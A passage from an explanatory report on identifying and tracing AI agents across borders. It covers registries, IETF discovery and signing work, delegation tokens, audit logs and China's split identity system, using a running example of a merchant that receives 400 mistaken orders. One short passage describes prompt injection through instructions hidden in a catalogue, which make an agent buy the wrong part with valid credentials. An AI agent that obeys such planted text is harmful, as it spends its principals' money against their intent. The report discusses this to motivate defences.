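- **Agent Name Service (ANS)** gives agents names and certificates, much as websites have.
- **ERC-8004** is a standard for recording agents as numbered tokens on Ethereum, a public blockchain.

The table compares them with the Chinese scheme.

| Design | How a lookup runs | Who can register | Who can remove an entry |
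|---|---|---|---|
| GB/Z 185 | Through a registration or discovery service | Those whose agents pass the checks | The registration provider |
| MCP Registry | Search of one list, which other registries can copy | Anyone who controls a suitable account or domain | The list's maintainers |
| A2A card | The client fetches the card from the operator's website | Anyone with a website | The operator |
| AGNTCY | Nodes tell the client which of them hold a matching record | Anyone who can publish through a node | Each node, for its own copy |
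| NANDA | The index points to a signed file, which gives the agent's address | Operators, through the index | The index's operator |
| Entra Agent ID | Search of one customer's directory | The customer's staff and approved software | The customer's administrators |
| ANS | The service returns an address and a certificate for a name | Operators that pass a registration authority's checks | The authority, which can revoke the certificate |
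| ERC-8004 | The client reads the token, then the file it points to | Anyone who pays the transaction fee | Nobody can erase the history, but the token's owner can change the file |

Most of these designs borrow from the internet, not from radio. A2A cards and the MCP Registry rely on domain names that operators already hold, and ANS adds certificates and renewals like those in the domain business. NANDA's index works like the domain name system, which directs a client to the server that has the full answer. AGNTCY is closer to internet routing, in which networks exchange information about what they can reach. A company that uses Entra assigns IDs to its own agents, just as a network assigns addresses from its own block.

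Radio call signs have had less influence. Like them, GB/Z 185 relies on a public authority and a code whose parts lead from the issuer to the holder, but it adds layers of registries like the internet's. A full ERC-8004 identifier also starts with a prefix, but the prefix identifies the blockchain that holds the record, not a country. None of the eight schemes gives the merchant a short public sign of which government to approach, as the W in W1AW does for a radio listener.

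### Keeping identifiers unique

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the Agent Identity Code as globally unique in *Multi-agent Collaboration Protocol Suite*, but in their February draft each gateway (the service that registers the agents attached to it) enforces uniqueness only within its own area. Two gateways could therefore issue the same code unless part of the code distinguished them. The registration centre number would do this if a central body allocated these numbers, as IANA does for the internet's regional registries.

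Chinese researchers have proposed more and less centralised registries. *ACPs* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) puts a root server at the top of a tree of registration servers. By January 2026 the same group was describing several autonomous domains, each of which would handle its own registration and discovery and keep a list of the other domains it trusted. Autonomous domains are easier for rival companies or countries to accept, but an agent registered in one domain can be unknown in another.

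*A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) has a neat compromise. Its root keeps no records of agents at all, only a list of trusted registries and the suffix that belongs to each. A lookup takes four steps:

1. A registry checks an agent and adds its own suffix to the agent's name.
2. A resolver, the service that answers lookups, downloads the list of trusted registries from the root.
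3. The resolver copies the agents' records from each registry on the list.
4. A client asks the resolver for a name or an ability, and the resolver searches its own index.

Two registries can both have an agent called "spare-parts-buyer" because their suffixes differ. The root also stays small. Its keeper would have to edit the list only when a registry joined, left or lost its trusted status, however many instances operators started. A test on one company's platform, Alibaba Cloud's Tongyi Qianwen, shows that the steps work, but persuading competing registries to accept one list is likely to be harder than the engineering.

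None of this stops one agent from having several identifiers. The Singapore company's agent could have a Chinese code, an ERC-8004 number and a card on the company's website. Even within China there is more than one kind of identifier. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* describes a separate Chinese system that ties agents to verified people and gives them names in the form agent-name@registry-suffix. A merchant that blocked the Chinese code might not recognise the same agent under its other names. Registries could reduce this problem by asking operators to declare an agent's other identifiers, but the operators with the most to hide would be the least likely to declare them.

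### False entries

An A2A card is probably the cheapest entry to fake, since anyone with a website can publish one under any company's name. An ERC-8004 entry costs a transaction fee. *Agent identity*, documentation from AGIRAILS, which sells tools for agents, warns that any agent can advertise any service name and that an owner can change an agent's name and description. It recommends relying on the ERC-8004 number or the owner's wallet address instead. This is good advice for recognising an agent seen before, but an owner with a bad record can buy a new number.

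Registries that issue certificates usually ask for more. Alibaba Cloud's *Register your first agent* requires a registrant to pass an identity check, control the agent's domain name and supply a certificate for its server. If Alibaba Cloud keeps the results of the identity check, it could tell a court who registered the agent, which control of a domain alone can't establish.

In Liu and colleagues' 2025 design, trusted providers such as telephone companies would create an agent's identifier from its owner's existing digital or telephone identity. A telephone company that has already verified its customers' identities could do this cheaply. But the identifier would be only as reliable as the original check, and in some countries it is still easy to get a telephone number under a false name.

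Another approach is to have two organisations check each entry. *OpenAgenet* (2026) separates registrar nodes, which validate applications and keep the registration records, from root nodes, which verify and publish them. In the three-tier system of the *Agent Identity Registry* draft, registrars would check evidence from an agent's hardware, and registry operators would ensure that identifiers were unique across providers.

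A second check helps only if the people doing it have a reason to find errors. A registrar that earns a fee for every agent it registers has a reason not to check carefully, and inaccuracies in domain records suggest that this is a real risk. An outside auditor could help by regularly picking a few hundred entries at random, contacting the operators and publishing each registrar's error rate.

An entry can also name the right company but exaggerate what its agent can do. *TessIndex* deals with this by giving each project, or each standalone agent, a blockchain contract that sets out the conditions for verifying its agents. This is useful to the US company, which has to choose an agent to order parts, but less useful to the merchant, because proof that an agent can place orders does not help after 400 wrong orders have arrived.

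### Stale entries

Outdated entries are probably a bigger problem for agents than for ships. Li, Liu and colleagues' *Multi-agent Collaboration Protocol Suites Architecture* (July 2026 draft) allows an agent to update its entry when its functions, address or status change, and to deregister when it leaves, but both steps are optional. An agent that crashes, or whose operator goes bankrupt, will not update its entry or deregister.

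Domain name registries deal with outdated entries by letting them lapse unless someone renews them. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025) includes registration and renewal times in its registry, so a client can see how recently the operator confirmed an entry. Short renewal periods would keep the registry current but make more work for honest operators. A year seems reasonable for a company's name and address, while the entry for a running copy of an agent might need to be renewed every few minutes, which its software could do automatically.

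Copies also go out of date. The resolver in *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* answers from its own index, and Li and colleagues' gateways exchange summaries of what their agents can do. A resolver that updated its index once an hour could show a revoked agent as valid for almost an hour, long enough for an agent ordering every nine seconds to place about 400 orders. For large orders, the merchant's software should therefore check with the original registry that the code is still valid. This takes a little longer and lets the registry see who is trading with whom, so it would be excessive when an agent only asks to read a catalogue.

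GB/Z 185 has an advantage here because it allows suspension. A provider could suspend the purchasing agent after twenty strange orders while people investigated, and reactivate it if the orders were genuine. With revocation alone, the provider would have to choose between doing nothing and cutting off a customer for good. The ministry's account describes no procedure for a harmed merchant, let alone a foreign one, to request a suspension. Without one, the merchant would depend on the goodwill of a registration provider whose paying customer is the other party to the dispute.

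A registry should keep the entries it removes, because a merchant may complain months later. A blockchain keeps every earlier version, but a central registry can mark an entry as closed and keep it, which costs less and lets the registry hide a person's home address.

Keeping two records of who owns an agent is risky because they can disagree. If an agent's blockchain token in *TessIndex* changed hands and nobody updated the central database, the merchant would find two different owners listed. A registry that uses both records should state in advance which one prevails.

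### Depending on one country or company

Each design in the table depends on a different party. GB/Z 185 depends on registration providers under Chinese law, and a foreign operator that lost its code after the standard became mandatory might have to leave the Chinese market. Entra Agent ID depends on Microsoft, but a more basic limitation is that the merchant can't search the Singapore company's private directory. A2A cards depend on the operator, who can take a card down as soon as someone complains.

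AGNTCY and ERC-8004 rely least on any one organisation. If a node closes, others may still hold the record, and no court can order Ethereum's developers to delete a token. This independence also makes a fraudulent entry harder to remove or correct. A judge in Singapore could order the company to correct its ERC-8004 file, but if the owner had disappeared with the private key, nobody else could do it. AFRINIC's troubles show what can happen to a registry that one country's courts control, but the merchant would probably still prefer a registry that is subject to some court's orders.

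The best arrangement for tracing agents would seem to combine three levels. A root would only list the recognised registries. National or regional registries would check operators and record who held each number, and operators would publish details of their own agents under their own domains. If one registry failed, the rest could carry on. The root's keeper could still make all of a country's operators look unidentified by leaving its registry off the list. Every registry should therefore keep its own copy of the list, so that the others can see a removal and refuse to follow it.

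### Finding agents with DAWN

The IETF is working on how a client finds an agent in the first place. In October 2026, it approved a working group called DAWN. Under the group's charter, *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), a client will be able to learn a small amount of public information: what type of resource it has found, how to reach it, which protocol it uses and what services it offers.

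The charter gives three settings:

- **A local network.** For example, a customer's phone could find all the agents in a shop.
- **One organisation.** An employee could find all the agents that the employer provides.
- **Cooperating parties.** Over the public internet, a company's customers could find all its agents.

The IETF's approved charter does not include searching the whole internet for agents, and it rules out ranking agents or matching them to what a user wants. When engineers discussed the plan in Vienna in July, Eric Rescorla asked whether anyone needed to ask the entire internet who could translate French into English, and later said that discovery at that scale was not plausible. Stephen Farrell doubted that the domain name system (DNS) could handle a request such as finding an MRI. Jari Arkko suggested limiting the work to discovering something from a known and trusted party,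 according to the IETF's minutes (2026), and the charter is close to his suggestion.

The group will consider building on DNS and on mDNS, a version for local networks that works without a central server. Benjamin Schwartz pointed out that devices already find printers in a similar way. With DNS, the Singapore company could publish its agents under a domain it already owns, and no new body would have to hand out names. Steven Mih objected that many agents have no domain name, and he did not want the people behind them to become second-class citizens. Ramesh Raskar, who leads NANDA, suggested a hybrid because different organisations may manage an agent's identity, its card and the running program.

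Mih's point is fair for individual developers. A domain costs only a few dollars a year, but it has to be renewed, and an agent that someone starts for an afternoon hardly needs one. It is reasonable to expect a company that takes on 400 orders to have a domain.

DAWN's charter excludes both identity management and trust evaluation. Usama Sardar argued in Vienna that leaving out trust made little sense because clients might discover malicious agents. Charles Eckel, who voted on the charter in August, welcomed the exclusion because it kept DAWN focused on discovery and left identity to other efforts. According to the ballot record, the IETF's WIMSE group was already taking up a draft on agent identity.

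Eckel is probably right that a narrow scope makes a standard easier to finish. Agentproto tried to cover more, and its scope was voted down the same week. But with narrow scopes, each group may assume another is handling accountability. Naveed Ihsanullah asked DAWN to name the identity and accountability properties it relies on, and who is responsible for them, before starting on the protocol. Under its charter, DAWN will coordinate with WIMSE and the OAuth group, which is less than Ihsanullah asked for.

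DAWN's charter became stricter about tampering. Under the August draft, the group only had to "consider" the confidentiality and integrity of the information that clients and servers exchange. Roman Danyliw blocked that draft, partly because the wording might let the group ignore both. The approved charter commits the group to protecting integrity, so a client should be able to tell if someone has altered an agent's address in transit.

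Discovery mainly helps the caller. The US company's agent could use DAWN to find the Singapore company's agent, but the merchant receives an order without having looked for anyone. The merchant could still use a lookup to check the order. If the order gave procurement.example as its source, the merchant's software could query that domain for its list of agents, provided the Singapore company made the list available to merchants as well as customers. If Spare Parts Buyer were missing from the list, the merchant could ask for payment in advance. If it were listed, the merchant would know that the company offers such an agent, but not that the agent sent the order, because anyone can copy a name from a public list.

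## Proving who sent a request and who authorised it

Telephone numbers are unique worldwide, yet for decades a caller with the right equipment could display somebody else's number on the recipient's screen. The caller's provider fills in the number, and other networks used to pass it on unchecked. This was tolerable while a few large companies placed nearly all calls. Once small firms could send thousands of calls an hour from software, fraudsters began displaying the numbers of banks and tax offices.

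SG-4821-0057 has the same weakness. The Japanese merchant could use a registry to find out who holds the number, but any agent could write that number on an order.

### Signed telephone calls

The United States responded with STIR/SHAKEN, a set of standards under which telephone companies sign the caller's number. After Congress passed a law in 2019, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required large providers to use it on the internet-based parts of their networks from 30 June 2021. A signed call goes through four steps:

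1. **Attestation.** The caller's provider decides how much it knows about the caller and the number.
2. **Signature.** It signs a short token containing both telephone numbers, the time, a level of attestation and a code for the call's point of origin.
3. **Delivery.** The token travels with the call.
4. **Check.** The receiving provider fetches the signer's certificate and checks the signature. It can then show its customer a tick or a warning, or block the call.

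There are three levels of attestation.

| Level | What the signer vouches for |
|---|---|
| A (full) | It knows the customer, and the customer may use this number |
| B (partial) | It knows the customer, but not whether the customer may use this number |
| C (gateway) | Only where it received the call from |

Calls from abroad often carry a C. A provider in another country usually has no certificate that US networks recognise, so its calls arrive unsigned. The US company that brings them into the country has no relationship with the caller, so it can vouch only for the point of entry. Since June 2023 the FCC has required these gateway companies to sign unsigned calls that show a US number, which increases the number of signed calls without providing more information about the callers. A C still helps investigators, because they can start tracing the call from the point of entry instead of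 working backwards from the victim.

Wider adoption would help, but adoption is uneven. Canada and France have brought in similar schemes, while the British regulator, Ofcom, decided in February 2024 not to introduce one for now. Even within one country, a call can lose its signature when it passes through older exchange equipment.

Complaints about robocalls to the US Federal Trade Commission fell from about 3.4 million in the 2021 financial year to about 1.1 million in 2024. This is encouraging, but signatures can explain only part of the fall, because over the same period regulators sued calling firms and cut off some providers, and many fraudsters moved to text messages.

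The scheme failed in January 2024. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in it. The calls showed the number of a local Democratic politician who had nothing to do with them. The cryptography worked correctly, but a provider called Lingo Telecom had signed the calls at level A, vouching for the number without checking that its customer could use it. Lingo later paid $1 million to settle the FCC's case.

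Agent schemes could usefully copy the levels, but a signed order should have separate levels for the sender and the buyer. The Singapore company knows its own sub-agent but has never dealt with the Brazilian firm, so it could honestly give an A for the sender but only a C for the buyer.

### Signed web requests

*Web Bot Auth* (Nottingham, 2025) lists the usual ways websites recognise software visitors: the IP address, the domain name registered for that address, and the User-Agent header, a line of text a program sends to identify itself. All have limitations. For example, anyone can copy a User-Agent, and IP addresses change.

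Nottingham proposed a working group on cryptographic identity for bots, and the IETF formed one. According to *WG Action*, the IETF notice announcing the group, bot operators may want to prove that a bot belongs to a particular company or product. Site operators want to manage their resources, and both want protection against impersonators.

The group's approach, also called Web Bot Auth, builds on an existing standard for signing web requests. Suppose the Singapore company's agent orders through the merchant's website:

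1. **Key publication.** The company creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private one and publishes the public one in a file at a standard location on its domain, procurement.example.
2. **Signature.** The agent signs chosen parts of its request, including the merchant's domain and the times at which the signature starts and expires. It adds the signature and a pointer to the key.
3. **Check.** The merchant's server, or a firm that filters its traffic, fetches the public key and checks the signature and the times.
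4. **Decision.** The merchant applies its own rules, such as credit for operators it knows and payment in advance for everyone else.

Signatures require very little computing. A common type takes up 64 bytes, and an ordinary processor can check thousands a second, so checking all 400 orders would take less than a second. Keeping the private key safe and replacing it regularly is likely to cost the company far more than the computing.

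A valid signature proves that somebody with a key published at procurement.example signed those parts of the request for this site, within the stated times. A thief could not reuse it at another shop, because the merchant's domain is part of what the agent signed. But the part number and quantity are in the body of the request, and the signature protects them only if the agent signs a digest of the body, a short code computed from its contents. Without the digest, an intermediary could change 4 units to 400 without invalidating the signature. Someone could also resend a copied order until the signature expires, unless the merchant rejects one-time codes it has already seen.

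If several copies of an agent share the key, the signature does not show which one sent the request. It also does not show that the Singapore company is properly registered, or that anyone in Brazil asked for spare parts. According to the minutes of the group's November 2025 meeting, David Schinazi explained that the group's charter covers agents as well as the crawlers that collect web pages, but explicitly excludes the end user (IETF (2025)).

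Some participants worried about what sites would do with the signatures. Eric Rescorla wanted to preserve anonymous browsing and suggested that the group work on protecting sites from heavy traffic instead of on telling bots apart. Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a bot from Consumer Reports, a US magazine that tests products. A shop that didn't want its prices compared could easily refuse the bot once the bot signed its requests. This is a real drawback, and a reason to offer better terms to visitors who sign instead of shutting out everyone who doesn't.

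Many agents will not sign their requests anyway. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing from the consultancy Public Digital, points out that some agents work inside the customer's own browser or app, where they may look to a service like an ordinary logged-in customer. This might even be better for the merchant. If the Brazilian firm's agent had used an employee's browser and the firm's own account, the merchant would have known whom to bill, although it would not have known that software had placed the orders.

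### Tokens, workloads and credentials

A signature from the Singapore company does not show whether its agent may spend the Brazilian firm's money. The usual way to pass on such permission is OAuth, which MCP's authorisation rules build on. The account owner approves a request, and an authorisation server issues a token. The token can record who issued it, on whose behalf, for which service, what it permits and when it expires.

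Many OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, like cinema tickets. An extension ties the token to a key, so a thief would need both.

OAuth is nearly two decades old and was designed mainly for apps whose users were there to click "approve". In September 2026 the OAuth group held a series of online meetings on whether its assumptions still hold when software acts with less human involvement (Flanagan, 2026, *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*).

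The IETF's WIMSE group works on the identity of workloads, its term for running programs. The platform that starts a program gives it an identifier and a short-lived certificate or signed token tied to a key. The program can then prove which workload it is without a stored password that someone could steal. The draft that defines these credentials had reached the group's last call for comments by July 2026, and its editors hoped to finish by November (IETF).

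WIMSE is also working on AIMS, an identity system for AI agents. Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, compares it with two independent proposals, both called AAuth. One, by Dick Hardt, has become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation. The other, by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, would extend OAuth. A merchant that asks its suppliers to "support AAuth" would have to say which one.

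Verifiable credentials can supply facts about the buyer. An issuer signs a set of statements, and the holder keeps them and shows them to whoever needs them, without involving the issuer each time. The Brazilian firm's bank could issue a credential with the firm's name, tax number and credit limit. With selective disclosure, the firm's agent could prove the limit and hide the rest:

- The bank adds a random value to each statement, computes a short code from the two together, and signs the list of codes.
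- The agent reveals only the credit limit and its random value.
- The merchant recomputes that one code and finds it on the signed list.

The merchant would learn that a bank vouches for, say, $5,000 without learning whose account it is. But the merchant would need to be able to enforce the bank's promise, since a credit limit alone does not oblige the bank to pay.

The formats for such credentials are not settled. Flanagan (2026), in *SPICE*, writes that different standards communities have developed overlapping models, formats and terminology for them. Flanagan co-chairs SPICE, an IETF group whose work includes selective disclosure. In April 2026 a credentials group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) saw a demonstration of MCPI, a proposed framework for agent identity, delegation and accountability on top of MCP. At the same meeting, according to the W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07*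 (2026), the group banned bots from its mailing list after recent problems with them.

### Two hops to Japan

Suppose the Brazilian firm allows the US company's agent to buy spare parts for up to $5,000 in total. That agent hires the Singapore company's agent, which orders from the merchant. The US company should then sign one token when its agent delegates the purchase, and the Singapore company should sign a second for the order.

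| Field | US token | Singapore token |
|---|---|---|
| On behalf of | The Brazilian firm | The Brazilian firm |
| Current actor | The US company's agent | SG-4821-0057 |
| Earlier actor | None | The US company's agent |
| Valid only at | The Singapore company | The merchant |
| Permission | Buy spare parts, $5,000 in total | Order part BX-20, up to $50 an order |
| Expires | 18:00 | 11:00 |
| Tied to | A key held by the US company's agent | A key held by instance 0057 |
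| Task | A shared trace ID | The same trace ID |

A pseudonym could replace the firm's name, so that the merchant doesn't learn the name from every order. The US company could look up the pseudonym later to identify the firm.

The merchant first has to decide whether to trust the Singapore company's signature. A service normally accepts OAuth tokens only from a server it already trusts. Under proposals for chaining identities between companies, the merchant's own server would check the foreign token and exchange it for a local one. This keeps the merchant's ordering system simple, but somebody still has to decide which foreign signers the server will accept. Two such organisations generally have no existing agreement that covers their interaction, according to an August draft posted with the IETF (*Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026)).

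The same draft recommends that no step should be able to widen authority, so the Singapore token should allow only actions that the US token also allows. The merchant sees only what the Singapore token allows. It has to trust the Singapore company not to have exceeded what the US company granted, because with existing bearer tokens, often only the issuer's own policy enforces the limit. The "earlier actor" entry doesn't solve this, because the Singapore company wrote that entry too, and under OAuth's standard for exchanging tokens, services must not base access decisions on earlier actors.

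Sending both signed grants with the order would let the merchant check the rule itself, but it would also reveal the Brazilian firm's full budget, which a buyer would rather not show a seller.

Narrowing can fail even when everyone follows the rule. The Singapore token limits each order to $50, so any single order fits within the US token's $5,000 budget. But 400 such orders come to $20,000. The budget runs out after the hundredth order, and the other 300 are unauthorised even though each one matches the Singapore token. The subset test therefore passes if A₁ and A₂ contain single orders and fails if they contain whole sequences of orders.

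Somebody therefore has to keep a running total. The merchant could do it if the Singapore token gave the total and the merchant were the only seller. If the sub-agent bought from five merchants, only the Singapore company could see the sum. If the US company's agent hired three sub-agents, only the US company could see the sum.

The delegation chain can also stop at a hop that doesn't use OAuth. In May 2026 Kieran Sweeney, an engineer at cred.ninja, asked on a WIMSE mailing list for guidance on chains in which one or more hops use browser cookies, API keys or a company's own session tokens instead. If the merchant's ordering system accepts only an API key, which is a fixed secret that identifies an account, the key will identify the Singapore company's account but carry no information about Brazil, however good the earlier tokens were.

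### Cancelling too late

Suppose the 400 orders start at 10:00 and arrive every nine seconds, so they would all arrive within the hour. At 10:20 somebody at the Brazilian firm notices them and withdraws permission. The firm may not know that the Singapore company exists, so it can cancel only with the US company.

The US token is no longer valid, but the merchant never sees it. The merchant checks the Singapore token's signature and expiry time. That token passes both checks until 11:00, so the merchant accepts about 267 more orders.

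There are two obvious fixes. The merchant could ask the issuer about the token's status before accepting each order, which works only if the cancellation has reached Singapore. Or the Singapore company could issue tokens that last five minutes, which would limit the damage to about 33 further orders. But the Singapore company would need to have its server check with the US company before every renewal, because automatic renewal would let the orders continue.

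It seems best to combine short-lived tokens for routine orders with a live check up the whole chain for large ones. Even so, the merchant will have shipped some parts before any cancellation arrives.

### NIST starts inside the company

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a project on these methods in a February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). NIST plans to build working examples from commercial products in its laboratories and publish a practice guide.

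The project would apply existing standards instead of writing new ones. As well as MCP and OAuth, the paper considers:

- OpenID Connect, which adds proof of a user's login to OAuth;
- SPIFFE and its software, SPIRE, which issue cryptographic identities to running programs;
- SCIM, which creates, updates and removes accounts across several systems;
- NGAC, which represents access rules as a graph that can change when something happens.

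Booth and colleagues mostly raise questions in the paper. For example, they ask whether an agent's identity should end with its task, how a company can give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do, and whether a user may see the combined answer when their agent draws on data from several sources. They also ask how to keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, and how to tie an agent's actions back to a human's authorisation.

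The first phase doesn't address the merchant's question, because it covers only companies' own agents, where the company can control both the agents and the systems they use. The paper leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, though later phases could include public-facing agents. Starting with a company's own agents is reasonable, because a company that can't trace them won't be much help to a merchant abroad. But a guide for a single company can assume one authorisation server that everybody trusts, and the main difficulty between Brazil and Japan is that they have no such server.

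### Provenance records

Tokens expire, but a merchant may need evidence for a complaint months later. A provenance record shows where an action came from and under what authority it was taken, and is kept in a way that exposes later changes. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a common design for these records. In one example, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The request passes through a booking agency's agent to an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Without linked records, the user can't tell which of the three agents was at fault.

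The design has four types of record. In the merchant's case, they would capture the following events.

| Record | Event |
|---|---|
| Interaction | The Brazilian firm's instruction to buy parts |
| Delegation | The handover from the US company's agent to the Singapore company's agent, with its limits |
| Authorisation transition | The cancellation at 10:20 |
| Action | Each order, as the system that received it saw it |

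Every record carries the shared trace ID and a reference to the event that led to it, so an investigator could trace an order back to the instruction behind it. Each party records its own part, so no central body has to watch everything, and comparing the merchant's records with the Singapore company's can reveal errors in either.

Kühlewind and Birkholz propose keeping the auditing service separate from the agent, because an agent that records itself cannot give outsiders reliable proof. They also describe a less demanding option in which each agent has its own store and sends its records to the other side's store. This requires more trust in the operators, but each side would hold a copy of the other's records.

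Two further mechanisms strengthen the records. Remote attestation provides evidence of which software was running, and how it was configured, when the action took place. Typically, a secure part of the computer measures the software and signs the result, and a separate verifier compares that result with the expected values. This could show that the Singapore company was running Spare Parts Buyer 2.1.0 and not an altered copy.

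A transparency log shows that a record existed at a certain time. The log's operator adds the record, or a code computed from it, to a list that can only grow, and returns a signed receipt. If the Singapore company rewrote a record after the complaint, the new version would not match the receipt.

Receipts can stay small even when the log is huge. Such logs usually combine the codes in pairs, and then the results in pairs, until a single code represents the whole list. Proving that a record is one of n in the log takes about log₂ n codes. A thousand firms might start 1.8 billion instances in a year, and proving that one of them is in the log would take 31 codes of 32 bytes each, or roughly one kilobyte.

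Neither mechanism ensures that a record is true, so if the Singapore company registers a false record straight away, the log will preserve it unchanged. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design does not address a service that refuses to record what happened, or operators who collude across all the roles.

The records would also be sensitive. Flanagan points out that an agent's interactions may reveal what a person was trying to accomplish as well as what they did. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest logging only a code for each conversation and keeping the text elsewhere. They would also allow a different identifier at each service, or encrypted identifiers that only an auditor can read. Even then, a log entry reveals when an interaction took place.

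In May 2026, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) asked the IETF for a session to form a working group on the proposal, and listed six areas of existing work that overlap with it, including OAuth, WIMSE and Web Bot Auth. The IETF declined the request on 6 July.

AUDIT had a session at the November meeting in San Francisco. The agenda excluded presentations of draft solutions and set aside half an hour for the scope and charter, followed by questions to attendees (IETF). As of early December 2026, no working group had been confirmed. Until one adopts the work, companies have no agreed format for exchanging such records.

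### Authorised but not intended

If the Brazilian firm needed part BX-02 and the US company's agent confused it with BX-20, the first hundred orders would still be within the permission the firm gave, because it had authorised "spare parts". Every signature would be valid and no token would have expired. The merchant could prove an unbroken chain of authority for the orders, even though nobody at the firm wanted BX-20.

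The interaction record might show where the mistake happened. If the instruction named BX-02 and the delegation record named BX-20, the US company's agent made the error. But if the instruction was "get more of the usual pads", the parties would have the exact wording and could still disagree about what it meant. A more specific permission would have helped more, because if the US token had included the part number, the Singapore company's software could have rejected the request before ordering anything.

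A valid chain does not show that the agent is safe either. If a dishonest supplier hid instructions in a catalogue, an attack called prompt injection, the agent could buy the wrong part with its genuine key and token. Attestation would not detect this, because the software would be unchanged.

Loosemore therefore recommends that services set their own limits as well as checking who sent a request and what the person allowed. Services could cap spending, ask for fresh confirmation before anything unusual or irreversible, issue a receipt, and provide a way to undo the action. If a buyer placed more than twenty identical orders in an hour, the merchant could hold the extra orders and ask a person to confirm them. An honest bulk buyer would lose a few minutes. The rule would also work for agents that arrive without credentials.

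The confirmation has to go to a person at the Brazilian firm, because a hijacked agent could approve its own orders. The merchant would need that person's contact details from a source other than the order.

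## Linking an agent to a responsible person in another country

Once the parts have shipped, the Japanese merchant needs somebody to bill. Signed tokens can show that instance 0057 placed the orders for a customer of the US company, but the customer may appear in them only under a pseudonym. Someone has to keep a record linking the pseudonym to a firm in Brazil. That record could be public, or the customer, the state or a group of independent parties could control access to it.

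### A name divided between two agencies

China's national identity layer for agents, which the state controls, ties an agent to a verified person but hides that person's name from every business the agent deals with. It is separate from the GB/Z 185 identity codes. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, a July 2026 paper by its designers, describes the system. The lead author, Yifan He, heads Red Date Technology, which helped build the system and owns shares in the venture that runs it. The co-authors work for government bodies that take part in it. They all have an interest in its success, though they are unusually open about its weaknesses.

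Three Chinese institutions share the work of linking an agent to a responsible person. The Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the police, knows who the person is. The State Information Center, a public institution under the national economic planning agency, knows which agents belong to a person but not the person's name. CNNIC, which runs the .cn domain, issues the agents' addresses but doesn't know who the person is or which agents belong to them.

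Linking an agent takes three steps, and a fourth follows whenever the agent has to prove the link:

1. **Identity check.** The person opens the Center's app, which sends them to the ministry's app. The ministry verifies their identity, partly with a live scan of their face.
2. **Reference number.** The ministry tells the Center that the check succeeded and supplies a reference number instead of a name. The Center always gets the same number for this person, while any other service would get a different one.
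3. **Agent link.** The person installs the Center's connector alongside the agent and registers the agent's public key. The Center issues a credential that ties the key to a pseudonymous identifier for the person.
4. **Use.** When a service demands proof, the agent uses the credential to produce a fresh proof for that call. The service checks it and keeps a copy.

A person goes through the first two steps once and repeats the third for each new agent. For companies, a government service that holds data on organisations checks identity.

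The table shows who would hold what about an invented person, Li Na.

| Holder | What it holds | What a thief would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | Reference 7731 belongs to Li Na | Names, but no agents |
| State Information Center | Reference 7731 belongs to this agent's owner | Agents, but no names |
| CNNIC | The agent's address, server and public key | How to reach the agent |
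| A shop the agent used | Proofs from the agent's calls | What the agent did there |

To trace the agent, a court or law-enforcement agency first orders the Center to hand over the reference number. It then orders the ministry to match the number to a name. Only the court or agency learns which name belongs to the agent, and neither the ministry nor the Center notifies Li Na.

Splitting the link between two institutions is safer than keeping it in a single database. A dishonest employee at either institution would find only half the link, and shops can't leak the responsible person's name because they never receive it.

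### What the split doesn't prevent

Both institutions belong to the same state, and only law and policy limit how many people an authority with power over both could trace. Each institution can log its own step, but nobody can currently combine the two logs into a full record of a trace. The designers call for an independent overseer, regular reviews and published statistics. They argue that the design is defensible only where courts and other institutions constrain the tracing authority in practice, and they decline to judge whether China's do.

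Front men are a second problem. Somebody could pay a student to pass the face scan once and then link a hundred agents to the student's identity. A trace would correctly lead to the student, who might know nothing about the agents and have no money.

When sub-agents share their parent's key, a trace identifies only the person responsible for the group. That may be enough to bring a claim against that person, but it doesn't identify which sub-agent went wrong.

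The designers also assume that people run agents on their own computers, phones or cloud accounts, but in the merchant's case the Brazilian firm uses an agent that the US company runs. If each company had linked its own agent, a trace from the orders would lead to the Singapore company and stop there. The merchant couldn't start a trace itself and would have to persuade a Chinese court or the police to do so.

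The Center can also cut off all of a person's agents without learning the person's name. Its rules allow this only when an authorised government agency formally requests it. The designers say it is still unsettled which agencies qualify and whether the person can appeal.

### Was there a launch?

The designers planned to open the system to the public in the third quarter of 2026. A launch was still unconfirmed in early December.

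Other Chinese systems did start. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, began a trial of its agent identity network in Beijing. Xiamen followed on 18 September, and its first real use was an agent for tracing the origin of goods from the BRICS countries, according to 新华网's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026). By October the network was accepting applications from companies, universities and developers (证券时报's *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入*).

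In October, CNNIC and Alibaba Cloud announced another platform, which combines domain names, certificates and a tamper-evident log. IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026) mentions neither the police ministry nor the State Information Center, so the platform seems to be a different system, though CNNIC is involved in both.

On 13 November, eleven government and party bodies issued rules on "distributed digital identity" (reproduced in 京报网's *全文｜分布式数字身份互通互认应用规定*, 2026). Registration is voluntary, the police verify individuals, and one article encourages using these identities for agents. The government evidently still wants something like the designers' system, but the rules don't show that it is running.

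### Naming the operator openly

The simplest alternative is to tell the merchant the identity of the agent's operator. "Know Your Agent" schemes extend to agents the checks that banks make on their customers. A provider verifies the person or company behind an agent and vouches for the agent to the services it visits. Otsuka and colleagues mention one such product, from Vouched, but find that these products use incompatible credentials and rely on different authorities.

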